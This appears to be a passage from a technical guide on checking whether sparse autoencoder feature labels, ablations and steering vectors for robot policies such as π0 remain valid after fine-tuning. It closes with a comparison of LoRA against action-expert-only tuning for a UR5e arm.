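Nearly all of the increase comes from the new scenes, so the SAE would have performed poorly on this robot even without tuning. If the tuned policy scored 15% on both sets of frames and the original scored 3% on both, tuning would be the likely cause.

Relabelling a feature takes more than its most active examples, because a vague label can fit almost any selection. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard a label as better supported if it predicts the feature's activity on new examples, including difficult cases where the feature should stay inactive. For "gripper closing on a cup", those cases would include an open gripper near a cup and a gripper closing on a bolt. If 45 of 50 labels pass, the 95% interval for the share that hold is about 79% to 96%. People won't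 agree perfectly on the original policy's features either, so running the same check on that policy gives a fairer baseline than perfect agreement.

Simple activity statistics can help find features outside the sample that are worth checking. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which compares VLAs with policies that also predict future images, uses measures such as how many episodes a feature appears in and how long it stays active. If a feature labelled "release" used to fire briefly once per episode and now stays active for half the episode, it probably needs a new label.

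For the ablations, it is best to change only the chosen feature and leave in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct:

$$a' = a + (\alpha - 1)\,f_i\,d_i$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature, and $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing. Writing back the full reconstruction without the feature instead mixes the feature's effect with the SAE's reconstruction errors. In a policy like OpenVLA, those errors alone can stop the robot from working.

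If the SAE still reconstructs activations well but the feature labels no longer fit, the SAE can stay, but its features need relabelling. If the labels hold but an ablation gives a different result, the feature's description is still usable, but the claim about its effect on the robot isn't. If an old steering vector still works, its strength should be retuned from a low value, first in simulation and then on the arm.

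### Two tuned versions of π0

A laboratory with labelled SAEs and probes for π0 might want to keep using them after tuning the model for a UR5e arm. It could use rank-32 LoRA in the language model and action expert and train the whole vision encoder. That recipe reached 0.74 task progress in the industrial study. It could also train only the action expert, which reached 0.15.

The LoRA recipe changes the vision encoder, so the laboratory cannot assume from the wiring alone that any earlier finding about how the policy processes images still holds. It should treat feature labels and probe results throughout the policy as unconfirmed. It should also redo the analysis of any circuit that runs from the image to the action, and retest causal roles only for features whose labels still hold.

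Running the old SAEs is a sensible first step before training new ones, because many features may still be recognisable on familiar scenes. Ruiz and colleagues tuned π0 with a similar recipe and found little drift in CKA on such scenes, though CKA can't confirm that individual features are unchanged. The test frames should include moved cameras and different lighting, because their policy often failed under such changes.

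If the laboratory trains only the action expert, it can keep every label and probe result for the backbone, provided that the new workspace resembles the scenes used in the original study. If that study used simulated kitchens, the laboratory still needs to check the SAEs on images of bolts and bearings. Circuits that end inside the backbone also remain valid. Claims about how a backbone feature affects the arm need retesting with the new expert, and so do all findings about features inside the expert. Those tests should measure changes in the planned action, because silencing a feature can barely lower the success rate of a policy that rarely succeeds.

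The LoRA version is the better choice for this robot, despite the extra work. Training only the expert would preserve far more of the earlier analysis of the backbone, but the robot wouldn't be able to do its job.
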